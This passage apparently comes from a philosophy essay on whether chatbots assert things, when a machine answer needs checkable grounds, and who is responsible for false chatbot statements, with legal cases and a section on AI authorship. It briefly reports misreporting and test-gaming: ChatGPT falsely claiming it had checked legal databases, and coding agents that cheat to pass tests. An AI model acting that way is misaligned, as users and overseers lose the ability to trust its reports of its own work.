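She can check the rule on the court's website or with an adviser. It is less clear how often people do check. In a survey reported in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of participants said they always verify factual content, and 51.6% said the same about numbers. Most of those who described the chatbot's role called it something like a tool or an assistant. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that in ordinary use people nevertheless treat chatbots as informants, since they argue with chatbots and cite them in discussions. People may well treat chatbots as informants and still verify their answers, but self-reports are weak evidence of how often they do so.

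The tenant, unlike the mathematician, has to consider what the system tends to do when nobody checks its work. A conscientious lawyer would ask which court issued the order and then look up the current rule. A chatbot would do the same if it had a stable aim of being accurate, or if training had simply given it this habit. The tenant needs evidence that the chatbot behaves this way, whether the cause is an aim or a habit.

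### Answering only with a certificate

In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, first posted in March 2026, Jülich proposes a rule for machine answers that could affect public debate, health, liberty or legal rights. A system may flatly assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate, meaning a set of grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge, much as anyone can inspect the grounds of a checked proof. Without one, the system must answer "Undetermined" and give the reason.

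The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that "*p* or not *p*" needs a way of establishing one side or the other. For example, he would not assert that the digit 7 either does or doesn't appear infinitely often in π until someone had a method of settling the question. Jülich applies this rule to what a machine may say and leaves open what is true.

His main example is an imaginary cabinet secretary suspected of selling oil leases for bribes. The system works with a public definition of serious corruption, under which a payment counts only if it is worth at least $500,000. If ℓ and *u* are the lowest and highest values that the records allow, the system treats the payment as large enough when ℓ ≥ 500,000 and as too small when *u* < 500,000. In any other case this part of the charge stays open. The secretary's case changes when a congressional committee publishes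 its findings:

| Part of the charge | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| He held office and awarded the leases | established | established |
| He received the payment | open | established |
| The terms favoured the company | open | established |
| The payment was large enough | open ($300,000–800,000) | established ($760,000–840,000) |
| The payment was in exchange for the terms | open | established |
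| Answer | Undetermined | Asserted |

Denying the charge is harder than asserting it, because a lack of evidence for one bribe doesn't rule out another. A denial needs grounds that exclude every exchange covered by the definition. Jülich also proves that a system that gives a certified yes or no for every case in its scope would be a procedure for deciding all of them. Where no such procedure exists, designers have to leave some cases undetermined, give up certificates, treat missing evidence as grounds for denial, or exclude the difficult cases.

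The proposal rests on the premise that a machine isn't entitled to pronounce on public matters just because it is usually right. It doesn't depend on whether chatbots can assert or believe anything. Jülich argues that journalists and experts can answer for their mistakes afterwards, but there may be nobody to answer for a machine's. His rule is therefore stricter than DeVilling's, which requires only enough confidence. Jülich would also ask what supports the particular answer.

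Jülich's rule has considerable drawbacks, many of which he acknowledges. Checking takes time and money, and users get fewer definite answers. The system also has to identify which claim a sentence makes, and he has no solution to this for open-ended conversation, where an insinuation can do as much harm as a statement. When the answer is "undetermined", a benefits office may still have to decide by a legal deadline, and a named person may look guilty if the answer never changes. Poorly documented groups may also get this answer more often than others. A certificate shows only that an answer meets the declared standard, so if the committee was corrupt, the system would still certify its finding.

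The rule is therefore most practical where institutions already keep suitable records. The tenant's certificate could be the current text of the law and a check that it covers her kind of order. It is much harder to say what would certify advice about whether to leave a job.

### Who answers for a false statement?

If a chatbot intends nothing, nobody can blame it for a false statement, but the statement may still cause serious harm. Bergstrom and Ogbunu blame careless designers for chatbots' bullshit, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater also blame some users. Magnus mentions the word "botshit", which its inventors define as made-up chatbot content that a person uses uncritically.

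Magnus also describes a 2023 case in which a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. The judge could hold the lawyers responsible without deciding whether ChatGPT asserts anything, because they had submitted the citations in their own names and so, in Sparrow and Flenady's terms, had vouched for them. The lawyer's question suggests that he was not wholly indifferent to whether the cases existed, so Frankfurt's concept of bullshit fits him imperfectly, but he relied on ChatGPT to check its own output.

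In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its website. The chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to compensate the customer because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

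This standard resembles Bergstrom and Ogbunu's charge against designers, but it is easier to apply. A court can examine what a company tested and which errors it knew about, and even a company that values truth can be careless. The standard also doesn't require the chatbot to have intentions. The tribunal's reasoning suggests that denying machines intentions makes it harder for companies to escape blame, not easier as people sometimes worry, because the airline could not pass responsibility to something incapable of bearing it.

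These two cases were relatively easy because somebody adopted the output or presented it to customers as their own information. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) discuss "proxy assertions", which AI systems can produce on behalf of people. A general-purpose chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person is a harder case. Its developer didn't choose the words, and the user may only have asked a question. Sparrow and Flenady warn that it can be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they never made and could not have verified. One can accept this and still hold a developer responsible for how it trained and tested the system, because it controlled those choices.

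Jülich also notes that a certificate gives people grounds for believing a claim even if no one takes responsibility for it, and that accepting responsibility for a claim adds no evidence that it is true. A company that promises to pay for mistakes has a motive to reduce them, but the tenant who misses her deadline still loses her appeal.

### Who counts as an author?

Mathematicians face a related question about credit. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose contributions from AI. It also reports that Anthropic lists Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs papers as a company, and that the Leiden Declaration, signed by thousands of mathematicians, reserves credit for humans.

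The disagreement arises partly because a name on a paper serves several purposes. It records who produced the work, gives them credit, and identifies someone who will answer questions and correct mistakes. If an author must be able to take responsibility, Sparrow and Flenady's argument rules Claude out, however much of the proof came from it. But leaving Claude out could mislead readers if authorship only records where the ideas came from, even if Claude has no intentions.

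Whether chatbots deserve credit in the sense of praise is a harder question. Cappelen and Dever attribute knowledge and goals to chatbots, so they have less reason than most to refuse it. Someone who denies that Claude has any aims would presumably not praise it for a discovery, just as they would not praise a telescope. Even people willing to praise Claude would have to say what they are praising, because "Claude" names a series of models, and each can run in many separate conversations at once. On Chalmers's view, the quasi-agent that found the proof might be a single thread that ended when the work was done.

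When a proof has been checked in Lean, readers don't have to take anyone's word that the steps are valid, which removes one traditional reason for wanting an author. They may still want a person who can explain why the argument works and whose earlier ideas it uses. A paper can meet these needs by stating what the model did and naming the people who answer for the result, whether or not it lists the model as an author.

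### Using chatbots without settling what they are

People who doubt that chatbots' outputs mean anything can still think chatbots are useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that interpreting the outputs often leads people to true beliefs and new knowledge. Landes, who thinks that chatbots only predict words, describes reading GPT-4o's advice on a moral dilemma and finding it so apt that it removed any doubt about the right answer. He could judge the advice for himself, just as a programmer can test code by running it. So a chatbot can be useful whether or not it understands what it writes.

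Describing a chatbot in terms of aims can still help users anticipate its mistakes. If training has rewarded a coding agent for passing tests, its mistakes are likely to cluster where the tests are weak. A user who describes the agent as trying to pass the tests will know to look there first, while someone who thinks of it as a kind of calculator may expect its mistakes to be scattered at random. The records of agents cheating suggest that this is a practical concern. The same reasoning applies to a shop's chatbot that behaves as if it wanted to close the sale.

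Describing a chatbot as having aims can also mislead. A user who decides that a chatbot wants to help may expect it to warn of dangers that nobody trained it to mention. Users can guard against this by treating an attributed aim as a prediction, and dropping it if the chatbot behaves otherwise. A programmer who denies that an agent's report of "all tests passed" is testimony can still notice that the agent behaves as if it wanted those tests to pass, and write a few new tests that it has never seen.
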